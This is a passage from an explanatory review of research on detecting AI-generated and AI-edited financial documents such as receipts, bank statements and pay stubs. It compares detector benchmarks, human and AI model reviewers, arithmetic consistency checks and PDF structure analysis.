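4. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.075, the detector marks exactly the 2,700 altered pixels and its F1 rises to 1.

The edit to the invented receipt covers the same share of the image as in a typical forgery from one of the study's receipt datasets. Across the datasets for which Zhao and colleagues give a figure, the typical share ranged from 0.27% to 4.17%. Edits cover 10% to 30% of the image in the photographs that researchers normally use to test general detectors, so a threshold that suits those photographs can be far too high for a receipt.

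A detector can also get a low F1 by marking too many pixels. Suppose it marks 20% of the same receipt, or 200,000 pixels, including 1,620 of the 2,700 altered ones. It has found 60% of the edit, but more than 99% of the pixels it marked are genuine, and its F1 is 0.016. With the same error rates, it would have an F1 of about 0.50 on a photograph if the edit covered a fifth of the image. Zhao and colleagues report that TruFor and similar detectors marked roughly 15% to 25% of the pixels in documents. Such a result would tell a reviewer little about which number to question.

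The paper gives both explanations for its low scores, but they cannot both apply to the same detector on the same image. A detector that marks nothing needs a lower threshold, while one that marks a fifth of the page needs a higher threshold or better evidence.

Zhao and colleagues then tested how much a new threshold could help by choosing one from a small sample of documents and applying it to the rest, without retraining the detector. In their best example, the detector PSCC-Net had an F1 of 0.104 on a set of real-world text forgeries. A threshold chosen from ten images raised it to 0.255, and one chosen from 200 raised it to 0.319. The best possible threshold for each image would have given about 0.50, so ten images recovered about 38% of the possible gain. In the abstract, they report that ten images recovered 39% to 55%, but the 55% came from 200 images.

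Even this improvement is uncertain, because the main results give PSCC-Net an F1 of 0.316 on the same dataset before any change of threshold, almost exactly what it reached after recalibration. For FFDN, a document detector, the starting figure matches the main table, and a new threshold raised F1 on forged receipts from 0.043 to 0.102, which is still poor. The researchers also chose most of their eight examples because recalibration looked likely to work. It made CAFTB-Net's results on receipts worse, because that detector gave nearly every pixel a high score.

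Some detectors were weaker at ranking pixels to begin with. TruFor's pixel AUC was 0.743 on receipts from *Find it again* (2023), a dataset of 988 scans, 163 of them forged. The best F1 of any detector on these receipts was 0.260. Zhao and colleagues used only 35 of the forgeries, so one or two unusual receipts could shift the results.

Training a detector on documents did not reliably make it work on other documents. A model trained on the DocTamper dataset had an F1 of 0.914 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.045 on another set of altered receipts. TruFor, which was not trained on documents, scored 0.664 on those receipts. Zhao and colleagues think the DocTamper model had learned quirks of how its training forgeries were made. A buyer who saw only the 0.914 would greatly overestimate how well the model would handle a new supplier's receipts.

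The benchmark does not measure how often a detector would flag a genuine receipt, which is what an employer most needs to know. The researchers calculated their scores only on forged images and left classifying whole images as genuine or forged for later work.

They also describe all eight datasets as older than AI editing. This is mostly true, but FantasyID, a set of mock identity cards, includes text that AI models replaced. Zhao and colleagues expected every detector's F1 to be close to zero on AI edits. But TruFor's F1 on the first AIForge-Doc set was 0.434, higher than its average of 0.34 on the mostly older forgeries in their study. The two studies used different documents and may have averaged their scores differently, so the higher score does not mean AI edits are easier to locate. The results do suggest that TruFor also has trouble with forgeries made before image models could edit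 documents convincingly.

### Text-heavy images drawn from scratch

When an image model draws a whole document, a detector can look for traces of the model anywhere on the page. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three general AI models on 20,000 images, half of them AI-made. About 80% of the images are screenshots and the rest show paper. Their subjects include politics, technology and entertainment, but there is no separate category for receipts. The table shows results for six of the 17 methods.

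| | Genuine images accepted | AI-made images caught |
|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.4% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| DFFreq | 99.6% | 32.5% |
| NPR | 99.5% | 24.7% |

GAPL was the most accurate overall, at 79.3%. Most of the others seldom flagged a genuine image but missed at least half of the fakes. A company that receives few forgeries might still prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it is less accurate overall and catches fewer fakes than GAPL, because it would flag only 12 of every 1,000 genuine images, while GAPL would flag 175.

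The overall scores may cover only one of the four image generators Zhang and colleagues used. For the six methods they broke down by generator, the overall score is identical to the score on GPT-Image-2 images. GAPL, for example, scored 79.3% both overall and on GPT-Image-2, but about 86% on each of the other three generators, so 79.3% cannot be its average across all four. If the main results are for GPT-Image-2 alone, they understate how well GAPL and several other methods do against weaker generators.

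Text seems to make detection harder. Zhang and colleagues compared the TextFake images with pictures of ordinary scenes, both made by GPT-Image-2. GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% of the pictures without text and 37.8% of those with it. GAPL's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 76.2%. Printed characters have many sharp edges, which can hide the small irregularities that detectors rely on. Fu and colleagues object that tests that mix image types and generation settings cannot show whether documents themselves cause such a drop. Using the same generator for both groups partly answers that objection, although a news page and a street scene differ in more than the amount of text.

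The researchers' other evidence about text is weaker. They sorted the images by number of characters and found that accuracy fell sharply as text increased. CNNDetection, for example, scored 89.1% on the tenth of images with the least text and 48.1% on the tenth with the most. But it caught only about 10% of fakes overall while accepting nearly every genuine image, so its high score on images with little text could just mean that few of them were fake.

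Ordinary handling of an image can also change the result. After further JPEG compression, GAPL's accuracy fell to 57.1%, and DFFreq classified every image as genuine. When the researchers added random noise, DFFreq classified nearly every image as fake. Websites and messaging services often compress uploaded pictures, so an employee could unintentionally defeat such a detector. The detector could also flag an honest claimant's grainy photograph as fake.

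Accuracy also differed between screenshots and images of paper. SPAI, which looks for unusual frequency patterns, was right on 70.2% of screenshots but 50.4% of images of paper. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right on 75.3% of screenshots and 88.1% of images of paper. A company that receives mostly photographs of paper receipts therefore cannot rely on the overall ranking of detectors.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested receipts separately. Its 12,095 images include 1,095 receipts generated by GPT-Image-2 and 986 real ones, along with posters, charts, tables and app screenshots. Four of the five specialised detectors caught fewer than 17% of the AI-made images across all categories. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% and wrongly flagged only 3% of the real images. It missed almost all of the AI-made tables, so it must have caught about 97% of the other AI-made images.

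This result is surprising because NPR caught only 24.7% of the fakes in TextFake. File formats may explain the difference. In TextRich, the AI-made images were PNGs and some of the real ones were JPEGs, so NPR may have detected the difference in compression as well as signs of AI. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by saving every TextFake image as a high-quality JPEG before the test. When Wang and colleagues compressed their own images more heavily, NPR's detection rate fell to nearly zero in all six categories, including receipts. In an expense system that receives compressed photographs, the rate is likely to be closer to zero than to 97%.

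Qwen3.5-27B, a general AI model, did better on receipts than on any other category. It caught 84.7% of the AI-made receipts and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones, but it caught only 6.9% of the AI-made tables. The receipt result is encouraging, particularly since nobody had trained the model for this test. GPT-4o's failure on AIForge-Doc does not contradict this result, because an image model that draws a whole receipt can make mistakes anywhere in it, while an edit to one digit leaves nearly all of the real receipt in place.

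The test may still have been easier than detecting forgeries in practice. All the real receipts came from SROIE, an older public collection of scans that includes receipts from many Malaysian businesses. Qwen could have told them apart from the newly generated receipts by style or scan quality. A fairer test would put real and AI-made receipts from the same kinds of shops through the same camera and upload system.

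### Published detectors and commercial products

AIForge-Doc v1, DocForge-Bench, TextFake and TextRich include no commercial system designed to detect document fraud. Most of the specialised detectors in these studies are academic software that anyone can download. Gemini, Claude and the GPT models are commercial products, but they were not built to check expense claims. A commercial fraud detector might do better because it has processed millions of customers' receipts, or because it also checks metadata and duplicate claims. It might equally rely on the same kind of pixel evidence and fail in the same way. A buyer could ask a vendor to run its product on one of the public datasets and on a sample of the buyer's own genuine documents.

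Tests of off-the-shelf detectors also cannot show how well a detector would work after training on recent forgeries. Wu and colleagues set aside 3,249 of their forgeries for training but did not train a detector on them. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that a newer detector was 95.77% accurate on GPT-Image-2 images, though that test was not limited to documents. Finding suitable training data is part of the difficulty. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) criticises earlier datasets for covering only one type of image, one language or a few image generators.

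## Whether retrained detectors keep up with new generators

Most of the detectors in those tests were trained on ordinary photographs or older kinds of edits. A detector might do much better if it were trained on documents, including forgeries from many image generators, and retrained soon after each new generator's release. Generators also have a lot in common, so a detector trained on the traces of several may also catch forgeries from one it wasn't trained on.

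*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method averaged 75.0% accuracy and the worst 37.5%, and the match between training data and test images affected the results more than the detector's design did. Developers can improve that match for existing generators, but not for ones that haven't been released yet.

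### Training on documents

Fu and colleagues measured how much harder documents are for detectors than other pictures. They used 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 photographs of other subjects. They then had the same image models recreate every picture at the same settings.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, DDA, the strongest of the six detectors, caught 72.7% of the recreated natural photographs but only 59.4% of the recreated documents. B-Free fell from 65.3% to 51.5%. Two detectors did slightly better on documents, but they caught fewer than a fifth of the fakes in either group. The gap also depended on the generator. With one model and setting, DDA's detection rate fell from 62.4% on photographs to 33.8% on documents, while with another it rose from 84.6% to 86.3%.

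Part of the difference arises because image models recreate the blank areas of a page almost unchanged. Most of the small errors appear around letters, table lines and stamps, where the model has to redraw sharp edges. DDA caught 44.6% of the fakes when it examined areas without text and 63.1% when it examined the areas with the most text.

In TextFake, Zhang and colleagues found that detectors became less accurate as the amount of text increased. Fu and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this, think the threshold is responsible. Many detectors give lower scores to dense text, whether it is genuine or AI-made, so a fixed threshold misses more of the fakes there. At the usual threshold of 0.5, B-Free caught 55.0% of fakes in areas without text and 44.8% in the densest areas. When the researchers reset the threshold for each kind of area to keep false positives at 5%, it caught 42.7%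 in areas without text and 58.5% in the densest. The explanation fits B-Free better than DDA, which did better on dense text with both the usual and the reset thresholds.

B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 for blank areas and 0.214 for dense text. A company that used a single threshold would therefore probably flag too many genuine documents with little text and miss too many forgeries with dense text.

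Fu and colleagues then trained three versions of their own detector and tested them on AIGDoc, their set of about 27,000 AI-made or AI-edited documents from 13 generators. The first version was trained on ordinary photographs and examined the centre of each image. The second was trained on the same photographs but examined the area with the most text. The third also examined that area, but was trained on 46,000 photographs of documents. The table gives the accuracy of each version on some of the 17 test sets, where guessing would score 50%.

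| | Photographs, centre | Photographs, densest text | Documents, densest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Lite, edits | 93.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, edits | 51.5% | 58.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, whole documents | 49.4% | 59.7% | 83.9% |
| Nano Banana 2, whole documents | 59.8% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Nano Banana 2, edits to digital originals | 49.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 sets | 69.5% | 79.1% | 85.3% |

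Looking at the densest text added 9.6 percentage points, and training on documents added another 6.2. The best existing detector, PROBE, averaged 70.2%.

None of the 13 generators supplied training images, which makes the result more impressive. An older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, made all the fakes in the training set by reconstructing real pictures. The detector still recognised most edits by Seedream 5.0 Lite, the newest generator in the test, released in July 2026. This is the best evidence so far that a detector can learn traces that later generators also leave.

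Training on documents did not help with every generator, though. On whole documents generated by Google's Nano Banana 2, it lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 60.5%. The detector did no better than guessing when that model had edited digital originals, meaning files that were never on paper. The AUC on those edits was 0.133, so in about 87% of pairs the detector gave the genuine file the higher forgery score. Fu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on camera images fail to generalise to digital documents. This is a serious weakness for lenders, because applicants often submit bank statements as downloaded files.

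A detector with an average accuracy of 85.3% could also raise many false alarms. The test sets contain equal numbers of genuine and fake documents, so it could catch every fake but wrongly flag 29% of the genuine documents, or flag no genuine documents but miss 29% of the fakes.

### Familiar and unseen generators

*Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* compares how detectors perform on generators they were trained on and on generators they were not. The researchers built DanceText, a dataset of 793,731 counterfeits based on 144,657 real images. It covers 108 types of image in six languages. They trained detectors on the output of five generators and kept the others for testing.

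DS-Net is a detector designed to depend less on any one generator. It is trained on AI-made pictures without text, cut into patches and shuffled. The shuffling destroys the meaning of the picture, so DS-Net has to learn from small traces of generation. Training on pictures without text lets it use the output of thousands of generators, far more than are available for text. DS-Net also compares two kinds of edited area, those where AI has replaced words and those where AI has erased them. Both contain traces of AI but only the first contains text, which helps the detector separate the traces from the writing.

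DS-Net labels each image as genuine, partly edited or entirely AI-made, so guessing would score about 33%. The table also gives an F1 score for how well it located the altered text, counting pieces of text rather than pixels.

| Test images | Accuracy | F1 for locating edits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar generators and image types | 93.2% | 0.836 |
| Unseen image types | 94.0% | 0.861 |
| Unseen languages | 92.6% | 0.721 |
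| Unseen generators | 80.8% | 0.687 |
| Unseen generators and image types | 67.9% | 0.453 |
| Unseen generators and languages | 63.5% | 0.394 |
| Commercial apps | 61.7% | 0.123 |
| Commercial apps and unseen image types | 66.2% | 0.243 |

Accuracy was 93.2% on familiar generators and 80.8% on unseen ones, so the error rate nearly tripled. New image types and new languages made almost no difference to accuracy on their own, but they made much more difference when the generator was also new. A lender that starts accepting a new kind of payslip could face a new image type and a new generator at the same time.

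Some of these errors would do no harm. If DS-Net labels an edited receipt as entirely AI-made, the employer still gets a useful warning. Accuracy at telling forged documents from genuine ones could therefore be higher than the figures in the table.

DS-Net's better design helped on unseen generators, where it lost 12 percentage points, compared with about 17 for seven rival detectors that the researchers retrained on the same data. It helped less on counterfeits that people made by hand with four commercial apps, where DS-Net was less than one point ahead of the best rival. The researchers blame the poor results there on the apps' private image models and on processing that hides traces. The results on app-made counterfeits matter most to an employer, because an employee is more likely to use an ordinary app than a research model.

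Some of the unseen generators in the test were older than the newest generators in the training set, and none came out after 2025. The 80.8% result therefore doesn't show how well DS-Net would do on images from GPT-Image-2, which was released in April 2026.

In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) found that detectors also did worse on photographs edited by the newer FLUX.1 models than on those edited by earlier models. Further training helped detectors locate edits in fully regenerated images, but it also biased them towards recognisable objects. Ordinary image enhancement can also weaken the traces that detectors rely on.

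### Adding each new generator

Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, trained the detector DeFakerOne on 12.5 million samples, including about 2.5 million documents, and designed a process to keep it up to date. After each round of training, an AI agent examines the detector's mistakes, chooses suitable image models and makes new fakes of the kinds the detector missed. The developers add these fakes to the training data and train the detector again. When a new image generator appears, the agent can automatically use it to make more fakes.

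DeFakerOne correctly classified 68 of 71 GPT-Image-2 images, an accuracy of 95.77%, while several other detectors scored below 51%. Only about 14 of the images were documents. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 99%, even if they were a fair sample. *Venus-DeFakerOne* describes only AI-made images in this test, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. If the agent had already added GPT-Image-2 images to the training data, the score would show fast retraining rather than an ability to recognise unseen generators.

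DeFakerOne averaged 87.4% on seven older sets of altered documents and other text images. It scored at least 92.8% on three sets from DocTamper, which also supplied some of its training data. On a set of altered signs and similar images, it scored 54.9%, while an older document detector scored 75.3%. On a separate test that mixed documents with faces and photographs, JPEG compression reduced DeFakerOne's accuracy from 91.8% to an average of 76.2%.

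Adding training data did not always help. When Ant Group added about 14 million images to its training set for fake faces, performance on face tests fell by 4.9%. Adding ordinary photographs made the detector worse on documents until the developers added more documents to restore the balance. Newer base models also did worse on documents than the older one that DeFakerOne uses. The developers think the newer models compress images more heavily before analysing them, which can remove faint traces around letters.

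Training on many kinds of forgery is not enough either. SICA, another detector that covers faces, photographs, AI images and documents, scored 53.7% on AIGDoc, only slightly better than guessing. Fu and colleagues did not test DeFakerOne, so it is unclear whether its larger and more varied training set would help it do better on the same documents.

### The delay before an update

Retraining starts only after a generator is available, because developers need examples of its output, but they can collect some quickly. Scam AI gathered 10,217 GPT-Image-2 images from Twitter in the first week after the model's launch in April 2026, and Ant Group published its GPT-Image-2 results on 15 May.

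To retrain a detector for expense claims, developers need receipts as well as images from social media, and each fake needs a comparable genuine receipt with the same file format and compression. They then have to check that the new version still catches older forgeries and does not flag more honest claimants, and customers have to install it. This need not take long for a large company with automatic systems, but some generators are hard to sample. For DanceText, for example, people made 12,000 counterfeits by hand in commercial apps.

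The 13 generators in AIGDoc came out between June 2025 and July 2026, about one a month. If updating a detector takes two months, it may always lack training on the two newest generators. Suppose it catches 90% of forgeries from familiar generators and 60% from new ones. If half of forgers switch to a new generator as soon as it comes out, the detector catches 75% of forgeries until it is updated. If all of them switch, it catches 60%.

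The drop would be smaller if forgers were slow to change tools. Many employees who fake a lunch receipt probably use whichever AI app they already have. But when a popular app replaces its image model, all its users switch generators at once without having to choose a new one.

### Checking the meaning as well as the pixels

A detector could stay effective for longer if it also looked for contradictions in the text, because a wrong total is an error regardless of which generator produced it. Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DocShield*, trained a model to look for both visual flaws and logical errors, and to check each against the other before giving a verdict. One of their examples is a baseball card that gives a player's batting average as .381, although 135 hits in 480 attempts make .281. The card also lists his birth year as 1987 and the year he turned professional as 1992.

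DocShield was right on 91.4% of the images in a test set built by Zeng and colleagues, most of whom also work at Ant Group. Its accuracy fell to 82.6% without the logical checks and 87.3% without the visual ones, so both contributed. The researchers built the set from existing public collections, so these results do not show whether DocShield can keep up with generators released later.

DocShield's score of 98.8% on T-SROIE, a set of altered receipts, is less impressive than it looks because every receipt in the test was forged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.9% on the same images while locating almost none of the altered text, which suggests that it labeled nearly everything a forgery.

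Zeng and colleagues report that DocShield misses flawless forgeries with no contradictions, and wrongly flags some genuine images that are blurred or have cluttered layouts. It also takes about 35 seconds per image on one graphics card, so checking 10,000 receipts would take about four days. A company could limit DocShield to documents that a faster check had already flagged, but any forgeries the faster check missed would then go unexamined.

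### Commercial services

Public tests of commercial services on documents are weak. IDScan.net, which sells identity checks, tested a rival service called TruthScan that advertises 99% accuracy. According to *We tested TruthScan on AI-generated and real IDs. Here's what we found*, the service caught 71% of AI-made identity documents and wrongly flagged 57% of genuine ones. It sometimes gave a handwritten signature as a reason for suspicion, although signatures are normal on driving licences.

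IDScan.net has an obvious interest in a bad result for TruthScan, and it gives no sample sizes. The percentages would fit groups of only seven documents each, with five fakes caught and four genuine documents flagged. This test is too weak to estimate TruthScan's error rates. IDScan.net's remarks about signatures are more useful, because they suggest TruthScan had not learned what ordinary identity documents look like.

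False alarms also occur with ordinary photographs. In April and May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested five commercial detectors, including Scam AI's, on 15 authentic photos from credible news outlets. The detectors labeled photos AI-made in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%), and one detector was wrong about six of the 15. The test was small and included no documents.

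### What keeping pace would require

A detector keeps pace if it still catches most forgeries from generators released after its last update, without flagging more genuine documents than the business can check. To test this, a buyer could choose a threshold using its own genuine documents and leave the detector unchanged for six months. The buyer would then test it on forgeries from every major generator released during those months, after sending them through the upload system its customers or employees use.

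The lowest detection rate for any single generator would matter as well as the average, because one popular generator could produce most of the forgeries a company receives. The false-positive rate would also have to stay low across different kinds of document.

No detector in these studies has passed such a test. Fu and colleagues' own detector comes closest, since it was trained on the output of a much older model than any in AIGDoc. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 99.5% across the 17 test sets, and release dates do not explain the difference. It did very well on the newest generator and poorly on one released five months earlier. A company would therefore not know how well the detector handled the next generator until someone had tested it on forgeries from that generator.

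## What reviewers, arithmetic and PDF analysis catch

DocShield used a trained model to find contradictions in documents, but people and ordinary software can also look for them by comparing a subtotal with the items above it, an account number with the same number on another page, or the internal structure of a PDF with that of the bank's usual files. These checks don't need retraining when a new image generator comes out, but they work only if the forger has made a mistake.

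### People and AI models on the same receipts

*GPT4o-Receipt* compared people with AI models on 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 people to rate about 100 receipts each for typography, layout and visible flaws, and to score each one overall from 1 (clearly artificial) to 5 (indistinguishable from real). The raters spent a median of 14 seconds per receipt. The researchers had five AI models rate appearance too, but also told them to assess the sums, tax, address and items, and to judge whether AI had made the receipt.

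People saw a bigger difference between real and AI-made receipts than any of the models did. On average, they rated real receipts 4.47 and AI-made ones 2.60, a gap of 1.87 points. The largest gap for a model was 1.38, for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet Claude's verdicts were the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines catches and false alarms, and is calculated here on whole receipts rather than pixels. Claude caught 909 of the 935 fakes and wrongly flagged 21 of the 300 real receipts.

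| | AI-made receipts caught | Real receipts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 |
| People, counting scores of 1 to 4 as "fake" | 93.1% | 30.7% | 0.917 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 |
| Flagging every receipt | 100% | 100% | 0.862 |
| People, counting scores of 1 to 3 as "fake" | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 |

The table has two rows for people because they scored each receipt and were not asked directly whether it was fake. The researchers decided in advance to count a score of 3 or lower as a judgment that the receipt was fake, and by that measure people did worse than Gemini. If a 4 also counts, people have a higher F1 than Gemini, though with many more false alarms. Claude did better than people at every threshold.

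The ratings imply an AUC of roughly 0.88, so people usually gave a real receipt a higher score than an AI-made one. People did little better than guessing in the later paired-image test, where forgers had altered only one field.

People also mistake normal features of real documents for signs of forgery. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, participants wrongly flagged 51% of real receipts, often citing creases, warped paper or uneven alignment, which are all normal in photographs of thermal-paper receipts. The study used only 20 real receipts, so a few odd ones could have raised that percentage. Looking for longer didn't seem to help. Across all image types in the study, accuracy was 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers and 60.6% for the slowest, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't decide about.

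### One receipt with a false subtotal

Zhang and colleagues think Claude beat people because it checked the sums. They give the example of a receipt whose items add up to $24.74 but whose printed subtotal is $24.99. The table shows this example with invented items.

| | Printed amount |
|---|---|
| Soup | $6.50 |
| Sandwich | $11.25 |
| Coffee | $3.49 |
| Cake | $3.50 |
| Subtotal | $24.99 |
| Tax at 8.25% | $2.06 |
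| Total | $27.05 |

The tax is correct for the printed subtotal, and the two add up to the printed total, so only someone who adds the four items will find the extra 25 cents. The receipt looks normal, so a person who spends 14 seconds on its typography will miss the error. But the researchers told people to judge appearance only, so their study doesn't show how well a reviewer with a calculator would do.

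It is also unclear how many of the AI-made receipts had wrong sums. Claude reported one on 97.2% of them and Gemini on 85.9%. The paper states that these assessments matched genuine errors, but lists the lack of independently verified arithmetic among its limitations. Each model gave its verdict and reasons together, so it could have reported a wrong sum because it had already classified the receipt as fake. A high rate of reported wrong sums on real receipts would have exposed this problem, but the published rates cover only the AI-made ones.

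The models had other clues as well. Every AI-made image was a PNG and every real one a JPEG, so a model might have detected signs of compression. Some of the fakes had placeholder addresses, and Claude reported a faulty address on 59.5% of the AI-made receipts. The fakes mostly imitated North American shops, while the real receipts came from a wider range of countries.

To estimate how the models would do if every sum were correct, the researchers ignored any alarm that rested on arithmetic alone. An alarm still counted if the model had also found a factual error or had scored the receipt 1 or 2 for realism. Claude's F1 fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. But Gemini gave no AI-made receipt a score that low, so its remaining detections all relied on factual errors. A forger who copied a real shop's address and menu would avoid many of those errors. The researchers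 did not test new receipts with correct sums, and they expect a forger who fixed both the numbers and the facts to be much harder to catch.

### Whether newer generators still get sums wrong

In the days after OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, commentators already disagreed about how well it handled arithmetic. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image generator is insanely good at faking receipts* predicted that its poor maths would expose fraudsters. Accounting blogger Blake Oliver's *You can now make realistic fake receipts with GPT-4o* said the maths worked "most of the time". Both views were based on a few examples.

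Errors seem to have been common in the larger GPT4o-Receipt collection, at least on receipts with eight to ten items, but the image model may not have caused all of them. The researchers first had GPT-4o write each receipt as text, including the totals, and then had an image model draw that text. If GPT-4o added the prices wrongly, the image model could have copied the wrong subtotal perfectly. The researchers kept both versions, so they could compare them to find out which model made each mistake. The distinction matters because mistakes in the text are easy to prevent with a calculator.

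OpenAI's later products make such mistakes easier to avoid. *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a thinking mode, introduced with that model in April 2026, that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. A system like this can work out a total before drawing it. Its successor, ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on 8 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), is also better at keeping to the facts in infographics, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Both improvements suggest that the newer model's receipts add up, but neither proves it.

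Fake receipts were still easier to detect than other fake photographs in *Can You Trust What You See?*, which tested six generators from late 2025 and early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash classified 90.0% of the receipt images correctly. It never flagged a real image, so it must have caught about 106 of the 120 fake receipts, or 88%, compared with 58% of the fakes across all categories. Wrong sums could explain the difference, but so could garbled text or odd product names. Any of these could also explain Qwen3.5-27B's success on AI-made receipts in the TextRich test.

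Someone could settle the question by generating a few hundred receipts with a current model and checking the totals. Until then, an employer can treat a wrong sum as a useful warning but should not take a correct one as evidence that a receipt is real.

### Equations for invoices, statements and pay stubs

Other financial documents offer more sums to check than a lunch receipt. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out several, including these three:

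- On an invoice, the total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount.
- On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous balance plus credits, minus debits, plus or minus any adjustments.
- On a pay stub, net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions, plus any additions such as reimbursements.

The bank statement is the hardest of the three to alter carelessly because each balance depends on the one before it. Suppose a statement opens at $1,200 and shows a salary payment of $2,800 followed by rent of $1,100. The next two balances are $4,000 and $2,900. If someone changes only the salary, to $3,800, the first of those balances should be $5,000, but the statement still shows $4,000. Changing a name or employer does not affect the arithmetic.

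Genuine documents can also fail these checks. The same paper lists rounding, tax rules, fees, reversed payments and unusual accounting conventions as possible reasons. The software may also have misread a digit, or the issuer may have made a mistake. A failed sum is therefore a reason to ask the applicant about it, and the software must be built to account for each issuer's conventions to avoid prompting too many questions.

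An AI model can also add up a receipt incorrectly. *DocMIDE* (2026) shows a language model adding ten prices from a receipt and getting $192.95 instead of $191.95. If that model were checking expense claims, an error like this could cause it to wrongly flag an honest employee's claim.

Researchers at the Bank of Montreal avoid this by leaving the calculation to ordinary software. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, in which a language model reads a rule and writes a formula, a calculator program works out the answer, and a second model checks that the formula matches the rule. They tested whether the system applied the bank's rules correctly on about 1,000 scans and images from Canadian mortgage applications, so the results don't include a detection rate for forgeries.

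The bank also runs a document-auditing system in production. Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) explain in *ESCROW* that the system's rules connect figures across pages and that its AI agent tends to miss unusual cases and invent values. A third of their 420 cases concerned answers with no basis in the source documents. They chose that proportion deliberately, so it is not an error rate, but it does show that the bank has to check the system's answers.

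### Loan reviewers and mismatched account numbers

Arithmetic checks can't detect a forgery that leaves every amount unchanged. The loan-reviewer study of October 2026 used forgeries of this kind to test whether experienced people would notice that someone had changed the applicant's identity.

Ren and colleagues began with 47 genuine PDFs that 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll firms had issued to the first author. Using an editing tool the team had built, AI coding agents replaced his details with those of three fictitious applicants and left every amount, date and balance unchanged. Some edits failed, so the team ended up with 134 files instead of the full 141. They also cite their earlier study, *Agents That Edit Documents*, as evidence that coding agents can make requested changes to real financial PDFs.

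The agents did not keep the new identities consistent. Some statements showed two different account numbers, and some tax forms for the same person had different taxpayer numbers. The researchers knowingly left these mismatches in. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* suggests that such errors are common when AI does long editing jobs. In its tests, leading models had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. Those tests covered general professional work rather than forged PDFs, and newer models may make fewer errors.

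The three reviewers were freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each was paid $25 or $30 to review one applicant's files. The task was advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes per file. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research, but not that anyone had altered the documents. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "Clear".

Only 14 judgements (10.6%) cited a real trace of the edits, and all 14 cited mismatched identifiers. The table shows how often reviewers found a trace, grouped by which traces the documents contained.

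| Mismatched identifiers | Judgements | Judgements citing a real trace |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers were much better at noticing two versions of a number in one file than at remembering a number from another file. Software would not have this difficulty. A program that compared every identifier could in principle have flagged the 101 of 132 files (77%) that contained a mismatch. A lender would probably catch fewer, because the researchers used the genuine originals to identify the mismatches, and a lender would not have those. The program could also flag honest applicants who have several accounts, a recent change of address, or statements that hide different digits of the same number. The study did not measure how often this would happen.

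Reviewers raised no supported concerns in the 31 files without a mismatch, but this could be due to chance. At the 6.4% rate for mismatches between files, they would have raised only about two. Most of the 31 files were also credit-card statements, which might be harder to question for other reasons.

In seven of the 14 judgements that cited a real trace, the reviewer also complained about cropped-looking transactions or uneven backgrounds, which were present in the genuine statements too. Reviewers marked three more files "Suspicious" for reasons unrelated to the forgery, such as a large transfer that was really a maturing certificate of deposit. The original account holder could have faced the same questions if he had applied for a loan with his real documents.

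The 10.6% is not an estimate of how often lenders catch forgeries. Only three reviewers took part, each with different files. The test included no genuine documents, and all the originals came from one person. One reviewer later reported having mislabelled some results and changed 18 of the study's 33 "Suspicious" judgements to "Clear", leaving 15. The first author, a Scam.ai employee, alone decided which concerns were real traces. The study also left out inflated salaries and balances, which lenders have good reason to fear and arithmetic might expose.

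### How software analyses a PDF

Some of the altered pay stubs still had the original holder's name in their bookmarks, the list of links that some PDF viewers show beside the page. No reviewer mentioned the name. Their viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks, but software that examined the whole file could have found it.

A PDF is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts and images, with a table that records where each one is. Grobler, Makura and Venter (2025), in *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery*, describe two ways of saving a change. A program can rewrite the whole file, or it can add the new objects and a new table at the end, after the old ones. An analysis of a submitted PDF might go through these steps:

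1. **Metadata.** The software reads which program produced the file and when anyone last changed it. A bank statement that names a graphic-design program deserves a closer look.
2. **Revision history.** It counts the additions at the end of the file. An extra one may be an edit, although adding a digital signature also creates one.
3. **Fonts.** It lists the fonts in the file. An editing program may have added one of its own for the new text.
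4. **Hidden objects.** It looks for text or images underneath other content, objects that a later revision has replaced, and embedded scripts.
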